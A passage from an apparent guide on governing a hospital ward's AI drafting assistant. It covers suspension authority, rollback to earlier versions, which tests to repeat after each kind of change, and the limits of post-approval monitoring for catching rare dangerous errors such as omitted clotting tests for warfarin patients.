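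Any doctor should be free to reject a draft from the ward assistant. The senior doctor on call should be able to suspend the assistant on a ward without waiting for proof that it caused harm. The named owner could extend the suspension to every ward. The committee should decide when to restart it, because someone who depends on the tool may want it back too soon.

The hospital should decide in advance how it will respond to each signal. A chart alarm might require an investigation within two working days, with a larger audit in the meantime. A confirmed severe failure that could affect other patients might require the hospital to suspend the affected function immediately. For example, if the laboratory feed fails, the hospital could switch off treatment plans but keep the explanations of medical terms.

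Suspending the assistant is also risky if doctors have come to rely on its drafts. Kellogg and colleagues warn that loss of skill can make a faulty model difficult to take offline, and recommend that professionals regularly practise important tasks without AI. A ward could work without the assistant one morning a month, which would also show whether staff can finish on time.

### Returning to an earlier version

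*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends that before hospitals use a high-risk tool, they prepare a rollback plan for returning to an earlier version that worked. For the ward assistant, that version includes the instructions, retrieval settings and data format as well as the model, because nobody has tested the old model with the new instructions.

The contract should require the vendor to announce changes and keep the previous version available for a set period. Otherwise, if an update is faulty, the hospital may have to choose between using it and having no assistant. A rollback may also fail if the hospital's own systems have changed since the earlier version ran, so staff should rerun the fixed cases and the invented patient before doctors use the restored version.

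Rolling back an update does not help patients who have already received a flawed plan, but the hospital can find them if each log entry records the assistant's version. Suppose a faulty update went unnoticed on the five wards for ten weeks. Of about 1,400 patients admitted in that time, about 70 would have started an interacting antibiotic while on warfarin. A pharmacist could review those 70 cases and contact anyone still at risk.

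Not every fault requires a rollback. Kellogg and colleagues note that hospitals can often correct a problem by changing the instructions, the retrieval database, the interface or the training of users. Some of these changes need testing before they go live.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New underlying model | The full set of tests, then a trial with a few experienced doctors |
| Edited instructions | Fixed cases, decisive-change pairs, and checks for omissions and unsupported claims |
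| New retrieval limit, source or record format | The deletion and outdated-list tests |
| Change to the laboratory or record system | The invented patient, with a check that every needed input arrives |
| New ward or group of patients | A silent run with those patients |
| New model grader | Its detection and false-alarm rates, before anyone compares new flags with old ones |
| New interface or way of working | The planted-error exercise |

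The hospital doesn't need to repeat these checks when an update only corrects the spelling in a menu. If the vendor can't explain what an update changed, the hospital should treat it as a new model.

### Can monitoring make up for weak evidence before approval?

Regulators are starting to rely more on evidence from real use. The FDA is considering this shift, and the UK government accepted all 44 recommendations of its National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare on 6 October 2026. According to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026), the government has committed to stronger checks after products reach the market, partly because a single assessment may not be enough for software that changes often.

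Monitoring after approval can catch rare errors that earlier testing is likely to miss. Suppose an assistant makes a dangerous error in one draft out of 2,000. A test on 300 independent records has only a 14% chance of including one. Over a year, the five wards' 36,500 drafts would contain about 18 such errors. No affordable test before approval would reliably find an error this rare, and a hospital that required certainty could never introduce an assistant.

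But the 18 errors are useful evidence only if someone recognises them, and people are much more likely to recognise a dose ten times too high than an omitted clotting test.

Monitoring also needs a baseline. Suppose 8% of the assistant's drafts contain a serious failure from the start, and the hospital has no good test results. If the hospital uses the first two months as the baseline, the three-sigma limit rises to ten failures a week. The chart would then sound an alarm only about once every three years.

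The promised evidence may also never arrive. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials and publications on every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to registered prospective trials, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. The search may have missed some studies, and the ward assistant is a different kind of product. Still, once a product is on sale, its maker has less reason to pay for a study that might count against it.

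Monitoring can reasonably replace some pre-launch evidence when a failure is easy to recognise, its harm is limited, and the hospital can stop the tool quickly. For example, a committee could accept uncertainty about advice on walking after pneumonia and have two wards report problems for a month. Before launch, the committee should measure how often the assistant omits the clotting tests, using enough patients who take warfarin, and it should keep reading the plans for such patients after launch.
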